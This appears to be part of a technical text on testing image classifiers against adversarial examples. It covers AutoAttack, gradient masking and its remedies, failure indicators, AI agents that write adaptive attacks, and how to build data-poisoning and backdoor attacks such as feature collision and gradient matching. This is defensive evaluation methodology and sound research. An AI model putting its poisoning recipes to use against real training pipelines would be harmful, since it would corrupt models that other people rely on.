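On the first model, the three gradient attacks agree to within about 2 points. On each of the next three, at least one attack fails badly. Square Attack is weak on most CIFAR-10 models, but it was the best or joint best single attack on all nine MNIST models. The DLR attack was the most reliable. Robust accuracy under it was always less than 12 points above the result for the best of the four attacks, while the gap for the cross-entropy attack reached 89 points.

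AutoAttack measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported on all but one of the 49 models with no random component. The drop exceeded 10 points on 13 models and 30 points on eight. On the exception, AutoAttack measured 52.84%, compared with 52.81% in the original paper, but the original test used 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on defences that use random numbers, averaging the gradient over 20 computations at each step. Robust accuracy fell by more than 10 points in seven of these tests.

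Many of the large drops came from the choice of loss. On five of the CIFAR-10 defences that lost more than 20 points, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy gave a robust accuracy within 4 points of the originally reported figure. The DLR attack then lowered it from 57–71% to 30–38%. Running the original kind of attack for longer would probably not have exposed the weakness of these defences.

### Cost and cheaper alternatives

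AutoAttack can be slow on large networks. In 2025, Pan, Wu and colleagues, in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, estimated that it needed about 115 and 177 hours on a single Nvidia V100 processor for the two models then leading *RobustBench*'s CIFAR-10 ranking. They also measured where the computation goes on a smaller model, in average passes through the network per image:

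| Attack | Robust accuracy | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 70.36% | 378 | 378 |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 67.78% | 649 | 642 |
| FAB | 68.26% | 1,299 | 639 |
| Square Attack | 74.05% | 3,873 | 0 |
| AutoAttack | 67.73% | 5,344 | 1,322 |

The DLR attack alone came within 0.05 percentage points of the full suite, or about five images in 10,000, with an eighth of the forward passes. On an ordinary adversarially trained model like this one, the other three attacks are mostly a precaution. A developer who tests many versions of such a model could reasonably use the DLR attack during development and save the full suite for the final version. Relying on the DLR attack alone would be risky with an unfamiliar defence, as the table of five models shows.

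Pan and colleagues' own *constraint-relaxation attack* temporarily lets pixels leave the permitted range, in the hope of getting past places where an ordinary search would stall. It uses the margin between the true logit and a target logit as its loss, and runs in cycles of 30 steps, halving the step size with each new cycle. For the pixel at 128 with a budget of 8, the usual range is 120–136 and the first cycle has a step size of 4. The range widens by one step size, to 116–140, during the first third of that cycle, and narrows to 124–132 for a single step two thirds of the way through. After every step, the attack clips a copy of the image to 120–136 and checks whether the copy fools the model, so a successful image never exceeds the budget.

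This attack found a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 RobustBench models, using on average about 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes. The differences in robust accuracy were small. Measured accuracy fell from 73.71% to 73.59% for the leading CIFAR-10 model, and the largest drop among the 50 models with published individual results was 0.71 percentage points.

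Some of this advantage may be luck, since AutoAttack starts from random points. To check, Pan and colleagues took 18 images that only their attack had broken and ran AutoAttack on each with 100 different random seeds. AutoAttack never broke ten of them and broke the other eight in 5% to 47% of runs. The new attack therefore finds some adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses.

Widening the range explains little of the saving in computation, though. Without the wider range, the new attack measured 73.71% on the leading model, the same as AutoAttack. The saving probably comes from other choices, such as leaving out the long random search and restarting only on images that the attack had nearly broken.

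A program can also choose which attacks to combine. The one that Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) present in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that break the most new images per extra step. If attack A breaks 400 images in 50 steps and attack B breaks 450 in 100, the program chooses A first, because it breaks 8 images per step and B only 4.5. It adds B later only if B breaks images that A missed. Liu and colleagues prove that this procedure achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible with the same number of steps. The guarantee applies only to the model used to choose the attacks, but the choices transferred well to other models. Liu and colleagues built one combination for L∞ and one for L2, each on a single CIFAR-10 model, and ran them unchanged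 on 45 *RobustBench* defences. The combinations gave a lower robust accuracy than any previously known evaluation on 29 of the 45 defences.

### The same attack in different libraries

Most testers download an attack rather than write their own, and the version they choose can change the result. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations, keeping the default settings and allowing 2,000 passes per image. On their optimality score, which has a maximum of 100%, the best versions of Auto-PGD reached about 97.5% for L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.6% for the basic iterative method, 93.2% for PGD and 62.9% for FGSM. Well-implemented PGD is thus only slightly worse than its successors when averaged over several models and budgets, although it can still fail badly against a particular defence.

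The differences between libraries were often larger. On ImageNet under L∞, Auto-PGD scored 97% in one library, which used the DLR loss by default, and 39.1% in its original code, which used cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 under L1, which adds up all the pixel changes, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in the original code and 26% in another library. That library made five random starts by default instead of one, so it used up its passes before searching for smaller changes. Without a limit on passes, the extra starts might only have made the test slower. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors, including one attack that crashed unless its starting points fooled the model on every image.

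The name "Auto-PGD" alone is not enough information to repeat the test. A report should also include the library and its version, the loss, the number of steps and the number of restarts.

### Does the best attack depend on the setting?

*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2023) broke well-known attacks into interchangeable parts and tried every combination. It used four losses, three ways of weighting pixels, three norms, four rules for updating the image, an optional random start, and an optional substitution that keeps pixels in range without clipping. This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, of which 568 were new. The paper tested them on seven datasets, three of images and four of websites, network traffic or malware, and compared each attack with the best result any of them achieved at each budget.

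No attack was best everywhere, and a change of setting could reverse the rankings. Under one L2 threat model on MNIST, the ten best attacks against an undefended network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 against an adversarially trained one. Rankings on CIFAR-10 did not resemble those on any other dataset, but rankings on similar tasks agreed better. Under L∞, attacks that did well on handwritten digits also did well on pictures of clothing, and attacks that did well on one set of network traffic did well on another.

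A random start, which is standard in PGD, usually helps an attack but can also weaken it. It was the better choice in 61% of the statistically significant comparisons on undefended models. Under L0, however, it changes many pixels at once and uses up most of the budget before the attack takes its first step. On adversarially trained malware detectors, attacks without a random start did better in 90% of comparisons.

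On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, cross-entropy beat DLR in 96% of Sheatsley and colleagues' comparisons, which seems to conflict with Croce and Hein's advice about losses. But Croce and Hein used one budget per model and tested defences from many research groups, including some with useless cross-entropy gradients. Sheatsley and colleagues averaged over many budgets and many unusual combinations of attack components, on models they had trained themselves with a cross-entropy attack. They suggest that a loss works especially well against a model trained with it. Using both losses, as AutoAttack does, avoids having to guess which result applies.

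The large number of new attacks matters less for the most common test. On an undefended MNIST network under L∞, the best of 192 attacks needed a perturbation budget of 0.22 to bring accuracy below 1%, compared with 0.24 for Auto-PGD with the DLR loss and 0.29 for PGD. Someone testing an image classifier under L∞ can start with a standard suite, but there is much less reason to trust it for testing a malware detector under L0.

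### RobustBench and defences fitted to the test

As of May 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model on *RobustBench* had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% at an L∞ budget of 8/255, which is an attack success rate of about 21%. The leading ImageNet model had a clean accuracy of 78.62% and a robust accuracy of 59.68% at 4/255, a success rate of about 24%. Undefended models had a robust accuracy of 0% on both datasets. Progress on CIFAR-10 has been considerable, since the best model in Croce and Hein's 2020 test reached a robust accuracy of 59.53% at 8/255. The current leading entry dates from 2024, however.

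A fixed public test could encourage developers to build defences that defeat AutoAttack in particular. They may do so without meaning to, by trying many designs and keeping the one with the best score. To limit this, *RobustBench* excludes defences whose gradients are generally zero, that use random numbers, or that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. Such features often obstruct gradient attacks without making the model much more robust. *RobustBench* also accepts results from adaptive attacks and reports the lowest robust accuracy known for each model. Its maintainers argue that, with these restrictions, a standard test is accurate enough in most cases.

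The constraint-relaxation attack lowered the leading models' scores by only a few tenths of a point, which supports their AutoAttack results, at least for adversarially trained networks. If the models had been closely fitted to AutoAttack, a different attack might have lowered their scores much more. But the two attacks are similar: both follow gradients of similar losses, and they broke almost exactly the same images on two models that Pan and colleagues examined. A defence that causes one attack to miss adversarial examples might well do the same to the other.

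Pan and colleagues list MeanSparse, a defence that modifies a network after training, at 72.08% under AutoAttack and 71.85% under their own attack. By May 2026, *RobustBench* listed what appears to be the same model at 68.94%. The table does not explain the change, but an adaptive attack is a plausible cause. If so, both standard attacks overestimated the model's robustness by about 3 points, even though their results were within a quarter of a point of each other.

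## Checking whether a low success rate comes from a weak attack

A common reason an attack misses adversarial examples is *gradient masking*, in which the model's gradients are useless to the attack. Networks trained on FGSM examples sometimes learn to mask their gradients. Masking can also come from the design of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three forms of this second kind and ways to recover a usable gradient from each.

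### Recovering a usable gradient

*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, either because the defence includes a step with no useful slope or because of numerical errors. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.25 before passing the image to the four-pixel classifier from the first section. The image (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4) becomes (0.25, 0.75, 0.5, 0.5), and its score rises from 0.15 to 0.45. A tiny change to a pixel doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the image unchanged.

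The remedy is *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA). The tester computes the model's output with the real rounding step, but computes the gradient as if that step returned its input unchanged. FGSM at ε = 0.1 then produces (0.1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.3), which rounds to (0, 1, 0.5, 0.25). The score falls to −0.675, so the model's answer changes from A to B.

The same shortcut works for other steps whose output stays close to their input, such as JPEG compression or noise removal. For steps that change the input more, the tester substitutes a smooth function that resembles the step. Each gradient is then slightly wrong, so the attack may need more iterations. The tester should use the substitute only to compute gradients, because when Athalye and colleagues also used it to compute the model's output, the attack became far weaker or failed completely.

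*Stochastic gradients* come from defences that use random numbers, for instance by resizing each image at random before classifying it. A gradient computed from one random draw may point the wrong way for the next. The remedy is *expectation over transformation* (EOT), which averages the gradient over n draws at every step:

average gradient = (1/n) × the sum of ∇ₓL(w, tᵢ(x), y) over the random transformations t₁ to tₙ.

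Suppose the slope at one pixel averages 0.1 but varies between draws with a standard deviation of 1. If the variation follows a normal distribution, a single draw gives the right sign 54% of the time, and the average of 100 draws gives it 84% of the time. Each step then takes 100 times as much computation. In the 2018 study, ten draws were enough for one defence that switched off neurons at random.

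*Vanishing or exploding gradients* come from defences that process an image many times in a row, for example by adjusting it repeatedly until it looks more like the training images. The gradient through all the rounds is the product of the slopes of the individual rounds. A hundred rounds with a slope of 0.8 shrink it by a factor of about 5 billion, and a hundred with a slope of 1.2 enlarge it by a factor of about 80 million.

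A *change of variables* can avoid the chain. Suppose the defence replaces each image with the most similar one that a generator network can produce, and let h(z) be the image that the generator makes from a list of numbers z. If the defence leaves generated images unchanged, the attacker can search over z instead of over pixels for an h(z) that lies within the budget of the original image and that the classifier gets wrong. The gradient then has to pass only through the generator and the classifier.

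### Six warning signs

Testers often do not know in advance that a defence masks gradients, but a few extra runs may reveal it. The first five signs below come from Athalye and colleagues, and the sixth from Carlini and colleagues.

1. FGSM succeeds more often than a multi-step attack. The multi-step attack can correct its course after the first step, so if it does worse it has probably become stuck.
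2. A black-box attack succeeds where a white-box attack fails. A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so the white-box attack is missing something. The tester should compare the two image by image, because the white-box attack may be better on average and still miss some images.
3. Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. Random changes are very inefficient, so anything they find should have been easy. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images.
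4. A larger budget does not raise the success rate. Every change that the smaller budget allows is also available under the larger one.
5. An attack with no budget does not reach 100%, although it could turn every image into one from another class.
6. Doubling the number of steps raises the success rate. The attack had not finished, so the tester should keep doubling until the rate levels off. At a budget of 8/255, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet usually level off within 100 or 1,000 steps, though one defence took a million.

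A useful variant of the fifth sign uses an L∞ budget of 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. This budget lets the attacker turn every image into the same plain grey rectangle. The model's input then contains no information about the original image, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy cannot exceed 10%, and any higher reported figure must be wrong.

### Reading a results table

Take an invented defence that removes noise from each image before classifying it. Its clean accuracy is 90% on 1,000 images in ten classes. The developer reports a robust accuracy of 68% at a budget of 8 grey levels, measured with 20 steps of PGD. A tester runs the other checks, then repeats them using BPDA for the noise remover:

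| Test | Robust accuracy, original gradients | Robust accuracy, with BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps, budget 8 | 68% | 12% |
| PGD, 40 steps, budget 8 | 61% | 12% |
| FGSM, budget 8 | 55% | 41% |
| Square Attack (uses no gradients), budget 8 | 42% | 42% |
| PGD, 20 steps, budget 16 | 67% | 1% |
| PGD, 20 steps, no budget | 35% | 0% |

The tester also runs a random search on 100 of the images that 20-step PGD failed to break. The search breaks 9 of them with the original gradients and none after the repair.

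All six signs appear in the original results. FGSM and Square Attack both break more images than PGD. Doubling the number of PGD steps breaks another 70 images, and doubling the perturbation budget breaks only 10 more. With no limit on the perturbation, PGD still fails on 350 images. The random search suggests that PGD missed easy adversarial examples for about 60 of the 680 images it failed to break.

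These signs show that the 68% is unreliable, but they don't reveal the true figure. Before the repair, the tester can say only that robust accuracy is at most 42%, based on the Square Attack result. BPDA lowers this upper bound to 12%, and the results are then in the expected order.

When there are signs that an attack is weak but the cause is unclear, the tester can switch off parts of the defence one at a time. If the defence uses random numbers, Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing them at one value. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty, since the randomness can no longer be stopping it. An attack is also probably faulty if it fails after the tester removes every component meant to provide security. The tester should also try a newly written attack on a model that other attacks are known to break.

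### The defences of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues tried their remedies on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed to resist white-box attacks, and none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the budgets that the defences' developers had chosen. Four of the broken defences show the size of the errors:

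| Defence | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% | BPDA |
| Rebuilding the image from patches, and similar transformations | over 60% | 0% | BPDA and EOT |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | EOT |
| PixelDefend, which moves images towards more probable ones | 46% | 9% | BPDA |

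Thermometer encoding replaces a pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. In the original evaluation, a white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, while adversarial examples made on a different model lowered it to 67%, a sign that the white-box attack was weak. A stronger attack lowered accuracy to 30%. That remaining accuracy came from adversarial training, which gave about 50% without the encoding, so the encoding had made the model less robust. The model had been trained against a weak attack, and this did not make it robust to a strong one.

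The developers of random resizing had attacked it using a small fixed set of resizing patterns, and thought attacking a larger set was computationally impossible. An attack that averaged over only a sample of patterns at each step produced images that fooled the model ten times out of ten.

The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces each digit image with one from a generator. Athalye and colleagues first used a change of variables to find generated images that the classifier mislabelled. A perfect version of the defence would have left these images unchanged, but the real version altered them slightly, which made the attack fail. They then switched to BPDA and succeeded on 45% of images. The two defences that did not rely on masking were adversarial training and a variant of it, and they could not refute the claims made for either.

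By 2020, developers tested nearly all new defences with an *adaptive attack*, which is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially lowered the measured accuracy of every one using existing techniques. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

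One of the thirteen defenses combined several networks using an error-correcting code. Its developers reported nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.5, which is impossible for the reason given above, yet they cited the curve that included this result as evidence against gradient masking. The attack had failed because a chain of logarithms and exponentials made the gradient numerically unstable. Removing that chain, using a margin loss and adding restarts lowered accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to under 5%.

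Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, kept only the largest outputs of each layer and set the rest to zero. This made the loss jump when an image changed slightly, so the gradient at one point was a poor guide to the loss nearby. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image. Their attack reduced accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16% for the version that also used adversarial training, although adversarial training alone would have given real robustness.

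A third defence was designed to detect adversarial examples by adding noise and measuring how the class scores (logits) shifted. Attacks that search for the smallest change stop just past the boundary between two classes, where noise easily changes the predicted class. PGD goes further and produces unusually confident errors. The detector could recognise both patterns, and its developers reported catching 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. Every altered image fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of them. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

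Similar problems have continued to appear. In a review of recent work, *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes two findings from 2025. The first is that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can mask gradients at certain settings, including some batch sizes and learning rates. The second is that earlier tests of defences that clean the input with diffusion models, a type of image generator, had computed gradients incorrectly and drawn too few random samples. When researchers corrected both mistakes, the defences' apparent robustness collapsed.

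### A defence that passes the checks

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of gradient masking in 2018 and warned that the list might be incomplete, but developers began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence did not mask gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found a counterexample in Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise inside a network and learns during training how much to add. Its developers had found none of the five signs in their tests.

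Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes, using adversarial training at a budget of 4/255. Under ten-step PGD, one version of the noise raised accuracy from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attack averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the network without noise. The other four versions they tested at this budget also did worse than the network without noise once PGD averaged its gradients.

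A likely reason for the false pass is that randomness also weakens the comparison attacks. Carlini and colleagues note that current gradient-free attacks do poorly against randomised models. If noise makes both white-box and black-box attacks fail more often, the white-box attack can still have the higher success rate, so the second sign, a black-box attack beating a white-box one, does not appear.

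Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the checks, but say that the checks may still miss some cases. Carlini and colleagues describe their own, longer checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient, because a completely ineffective defence could pass every item and some of the strongest defences do not satisfy them all.

### Indicators of attack failure

The signs compare whole attacks, so the tester has to run several of them. It is also possible to look for faults inside a single attack. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022), define six indicators that a program can compute, each linked to a repair:

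| Indicator | When it is triggered | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Use BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | At 100 random points very close to the image, the loss differs by 10% or more on average | Use EOT |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that was not one | Keep the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps produced at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Add steps or enlarge them |
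| Transfer failure | The result fools the simplified model used for the attack but not the full defence | Attack the full defence |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no budget | Change the loss |

The tester runs the first two checks on a few images before the full attack, because a bad gradient would make the whole run useless. The next three checks come after the attack, and the last is for attacks that still fail without an explanation. The final two repairs require someone to understand the defence, so the procedure is only partly automatic.

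Pintor and colleagues applied it to seven defences, using 100 test images for each. The original test of one defence, a group of networks trained to differ from one another, had used only ten PGD steps. The indicator for incomplete optimisation triggered on every image, and increasing the number of steps to 100 lowered accuracy from 48% to 0%. For *defensive distillation*, which trains a network in a way that makes its gradients numerically unstable, computing the loss from the logits lowered accuracy from 95% to 1%.

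Repairing the attack on k-Winners-Take-All lowered the defence's accuracy from 67% to 9%, but two indicators were still triggered on some images, which suggested that a better attack existed. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced accuracy to 0% on a version of this defence.

The last indicator was also triggered on six more recent defences, several of which appear on *RobustBench*. Pintor and colleagues consider those evaluations unreliable. An attack that gets stuck without a budget is worth investigating, but this alone does not show how far the accuracy measured within the budget is from the true value. Pintor and colleagues also say that a stronger attack may exist even when no indicator is triggered.

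### Planting a weakness

Another way to test an attack is to give it a model that certainly has an adversarial example and see whether it finds one. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, build such a model from the defence itself, separately for each test image:

1. They create slightly altered copies of the image well inside the budget, and others at its limit.
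2. They keep all the network's layers except the last, and train a new last layer to separate the two groups.
3. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every copy at the limit is an adversarial example for the original image. Otherwise they skip the image.
4. They run the attack under examination on the new model, and count a pass if it finds any error within the budget.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack passes, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. They also run a random search with about as many tries as the attack. If the random search does nearly as well, the planted examples were too easy to find.

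The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences used attacks that failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences. One of the two still unbroken used a teacher network to guide training, and its original attack scored 0.04 on the test. The evaluation code had let the network's normalisation layers keep changing while the attack ran. Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, which raised the score to 1.0 and lowered the defence's robust accuracy from the reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

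The other defense used a detector, which the original attack had ignored. Such an attack might pass the ordinary test if the detector flags few of the new model's inputs. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add an inverted test, in which the attack has to find errors that the detector does flag. The original attack scored 0.26 on the ordinary test and 0.63 on the inverted one. An attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and lowered robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

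Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the developers had run a sound attack with the model's predicted label instead of the true one, so the attack sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test could not detect this error because the new model always classifies the original image correctly. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random search succeeded more than 75% of the time. Passing is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a sound evaluation. Failing shows only that the attack is inadequate, so the defence's true robustness remains unknown.

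### A defence that makes attacks aim at the wrong goal

An attack can have good gradients and still fail because it optimises the wrong objective. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, found this problem in defences that give every real class a "dummy" partner, so a ten-class model has twenty logits. In training, the model learns to assign unaltered cats to "cat" and adversarial cats to "dummy cat". At test time, it converts "dummy cat" back to "cat", so either output counts as correct.

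Suppose an attack changes a picture of a cat until the logits are 2.5 for "cat", 3.5 for "dummy cat" and at most 2.2 for anything else. A standard attack tries to push the true class below some other class, and by that measure it has succeeded. But the model still answers "cat". To cause a real error, the attack has to satisfy

max(z_cat, z_dummy cat) < the highest logit of any other class.

Yu and colleagues wrote a loss that lowers both logits and concentrates on the larger one. The weight on the true class is

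a = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(z_cat − z_dummy cat))),

and the dummy class receives 1 − a. With c = 2, close to the value that worked best on their main example, the weights here are 12% on "cat" and 88% on "dummy cat".

That example was a CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 88.81%, tested at a budget of 8/255. AutoAttack measured a robust accuracy of 58.61%. The adapted attack lowered it to 32.01% in 100 steps, and to 29.52% in a 1,000-step version that also aimed at particular wrong labels. After only three steps, the adapted attack had lowered accuracy further than AutoAttack did in 4,900. On two other CIFAR-10 models with dummy classes, it lowered accuracy from 57.18% to 31.32% and from 50.18% to 39.83%.

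Adding more standard attacks would probably not have revealed the problem, because they are also designed to push the true class below another class. This includes the attack in AutoAttack that uses no gradients. The planted-weakness test could also miss this fault unless the tester adapted it, since it replaces the last layer, where the dummy classes are. A tester who read how the model turns logits into an answer could have spotted the mismatch before running anything.

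### Can AI write the adaptive attack?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. Parts of the work can be, however. Talluri's *AUTO-ART* screens models for masking before running expensive attacks, and was right about 92% of the configurations it flagged. That figure does not measure how many masked models it missed, which matters more to someone whose model was not flagged.

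Understanding an unfamiliar defence is harder to automate than running an attack. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the best adaptive attack on most image defences was one that a person programmed and ran. Much of the effort goes into the defence's code. Carlini and colleagues report that reimplementing the defences in the 2018 study took five times as long as evaluating them.

Language models can now do some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break image defences without human help. The benchmark contains simplified, homework-style defences and defences with their original research code. In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the simplified defences but only 37% of those with original code.

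Success against the simplified defences did not reliably predict success against real ones. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the simplified defences and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 79%, but Sonnet 3.5 broke only 13% of the real ones, compared with 30% for Opus 4. Much stronger models have appeared since, so 37% is probably well below what agents can do now.

Even at 37%, the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated is too strong. An agent can read each defence's code and write a different attack for it, even if no fixed program suits every defence. *Claudini* (2026), which used agents to design attacks on language models, argues that such automated research should become the minimum standard for testing defences. It would be a reasonable addition to the checks above for image defences. Anyone can easily verify an agent's success by running its adversarial examples through the model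 and measuring their distance from the originals.

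## Kinds of training-time poisoning and the measure each needs

Poisoned data has no effect until someone trains a model on it, so a poisoning test needs at least one training run and usually many, whereas a tester can run an adversarial example through a finished model. The right measure depends on whether the attacker wants to make the model worse at everything, cause one particular error, or cause errors only when the input contains a trigger.

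### Choosing data that will train a bad model

An attacker who poisons a training set faces two optimisation problems, one inside the other. He looks for the poison P that

minimises A(w*), where w* minimises the average of L(w, x, y) over the clean data and P together.

The developer solves the inner problem by training the model as usual. The outer problem is the attacker's, and his goal determines A:

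- To degrade the model in general, A is the average loss on ordinary inputs with a minus sign in front.
- To have one chosen input t classified as y′, A is L(w*, t, y′).
- To plant a backdoor, A is the sum of two averages: the loss for the label y′ on inputs with the trigger, and the loss for the true label on inputs without it.

Adversarial training has the same nested form with the roles exchanged, since there the attack is the inner problem.

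For a support vector machine, an attacker can solve the outer problem approximately with gradients, as Biggio and colleagues did in 2012. A tiny change to one training example shifts the machine's solution smoothly as long as the same examples continue to determine the boundary, so they could calculate how each pixel of the poisoned image affected errors on other images.

A deep network's final weights come from thousands of small training steps, and the poison may influence all of them. To calculate the exact gradient of that influence, an attacker has to work back through the whole of training. MetaPoison approximates the gradient by looking only a few steps ahead in each of 24 networks at different stages of training. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Witches' Brew* that this takes as much computation as nearly 8,900 passes through the training data. The attacker also rarely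 knows the network's random initial weights or the order of the training examples, so poison that works in one training run may fail in the next.

Most attacks on deep networks therefore solve an easier problem instead of the nested one, such as giving two images similar representations in a pretrained network. The simplest attacks need no optimisation.

### General degradation

*Label flipping* gives some training examples wrong labels. Its effect is measured as the drop in accuracy from a model trained on clean data to one trained on the poisoned data, with both tested on the same unaltered inputs. If the first model is 90% accurate and the second 83%, the attack lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points.

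The test inputs must be separate from any the attacker used to design the poison. Biggio and colleagues found that errors on the 500 images they had used to design their poison generally overstated the damage, compared with errors on about 2,000 other images per digit.

As the poisoned image became more harmful than one with only a flipped label, its label also looked less wrong. A 7 labeled "1" gradually lost the bend in its lower stroke until it resembled a 1.

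### Targeted poisoning without a trigger

Now suppose that the attacker wants the model to call one particular photograph of a fish a dog, and that he cannot alter this photograph. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, proposed *feature collision*. The attacker takes a picture of a dog, b, and alters it until the network represents it internally in almost the same way as the fish, t. The poison is the image x that minimises

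‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

f(x) is the output of the layer just before the final classification layer, and the double bars stand for L2 length. The first term brings the poison's features close to those of the fish. The second keeps the picture close to the original dog, with β setting how strongly. If the developer trains only the final layer, that layer learns to label the poison "dog". The fish has almost the same features, so it is usually labelled "dog" too.

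This is a clean-label attack, because the poison still looks like a dog and a person would label it as one. The attacker can leave it on the web and wait for someone to collect it. A tester should still check the images, because some attacks published as clean-label visibly damage them. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) reproduced several such attacks in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* and found that one had made a cat unrecognisable and another had covered an aeroplane in noise. They recommend a fixed L∞ limit of 8/255 on the change to each poison image, which weakened every attack they tried.

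Clean accuracy cannot measure the success of a targeted attack, because one extra error in a test set of 1,099 images lowers it by only 0.09 points. Shafahi and colleagues instead ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different target image, a new poison and a newly trained final layer. One poison image was enough every time, for a success rate of 100%, and clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 points from 99.5%. They caution that the success rate is unusually high because the final layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit any labels.

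When Shafahi and colleagues trained all the layers, a single poison failed because the early layers adapted to it and separated it from the target again. They then used 50 poisons made from different base images, each with a copy of the target blended in at 30% opacity. When the aim was to have a bird classified as a dog, this succeeded in about 60% of 30 trials, with a margin of error of about 18 points either way. A trial counted as a failure if the bird was classified as anything other than a dog.

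*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) addresses a different weakness, which is that two images with matching features in one network may have quite different features in another. Its *convex polytope* attack surrounds the target with several poisons instead of matching it with one. It minimises

‖f(t) − (c₁f(x₁) + … + c_J f(x_J))‖² / ‖f(t)‖²,

where x₁ to x_J are the poisons and the weights c₁ to c_J are not negative and add up to 1. If the target's features lie exactly midway between those of two poisons, and a linear final layer gives the poisons "dog" scores of 0.4 and 0.8, then it must give the target a score of 0.6. The poisons do not have to be close to the target for this to work, so the attack has a better chance against a network the attacker has not seen.

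### Gradient matching

Training follows gradients, so an attacker can also try to control the gradient that his poison produces. The direct way to have t classified as y′ would be to add t to the training data with that label. A clean-label attacker cannot do this, but he can make correctly labelled poisons whose gradient points the same way. Geiping and colleagues minimise

1 − cos(∇_w L(w, t, y′), the sum of ∇_w L(w, xᵢ, yᵢ) over the poisons),

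where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, both taken with respect to the weights. The result is 0 when the gradients point in the same direction. The weights w come from an ordinary trained network and stay fixed while the attacker designs the poisons.

For example, suppose an attacker wants the four-pixel classifier to label the target t = (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4) as B. The target has a score of 0.15, so its label is A. The attacker starts with a genuine B image, (0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1), which has a score of −0.75, and moves each pixel by 0.1 towards the target. The resulting poison, (0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2), still has a negative score.

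| Training image, labelled B | Cosine with the target's gradient | Target's score after one training step | Target's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.90 | 0.01 | A |
| Poison | 0.97 | −0.05 | B |

The training step here subtracts half of the gradient from the weights and leaves the constant 0.7 unchanged. The poison works better partly because the gradients are better aligned and partly because it lies closer to the boundary, which makes its gradient larger. In a linear model, gradients align only if the images are similar, but in a deep network, images that look quite different can have similar gradients.

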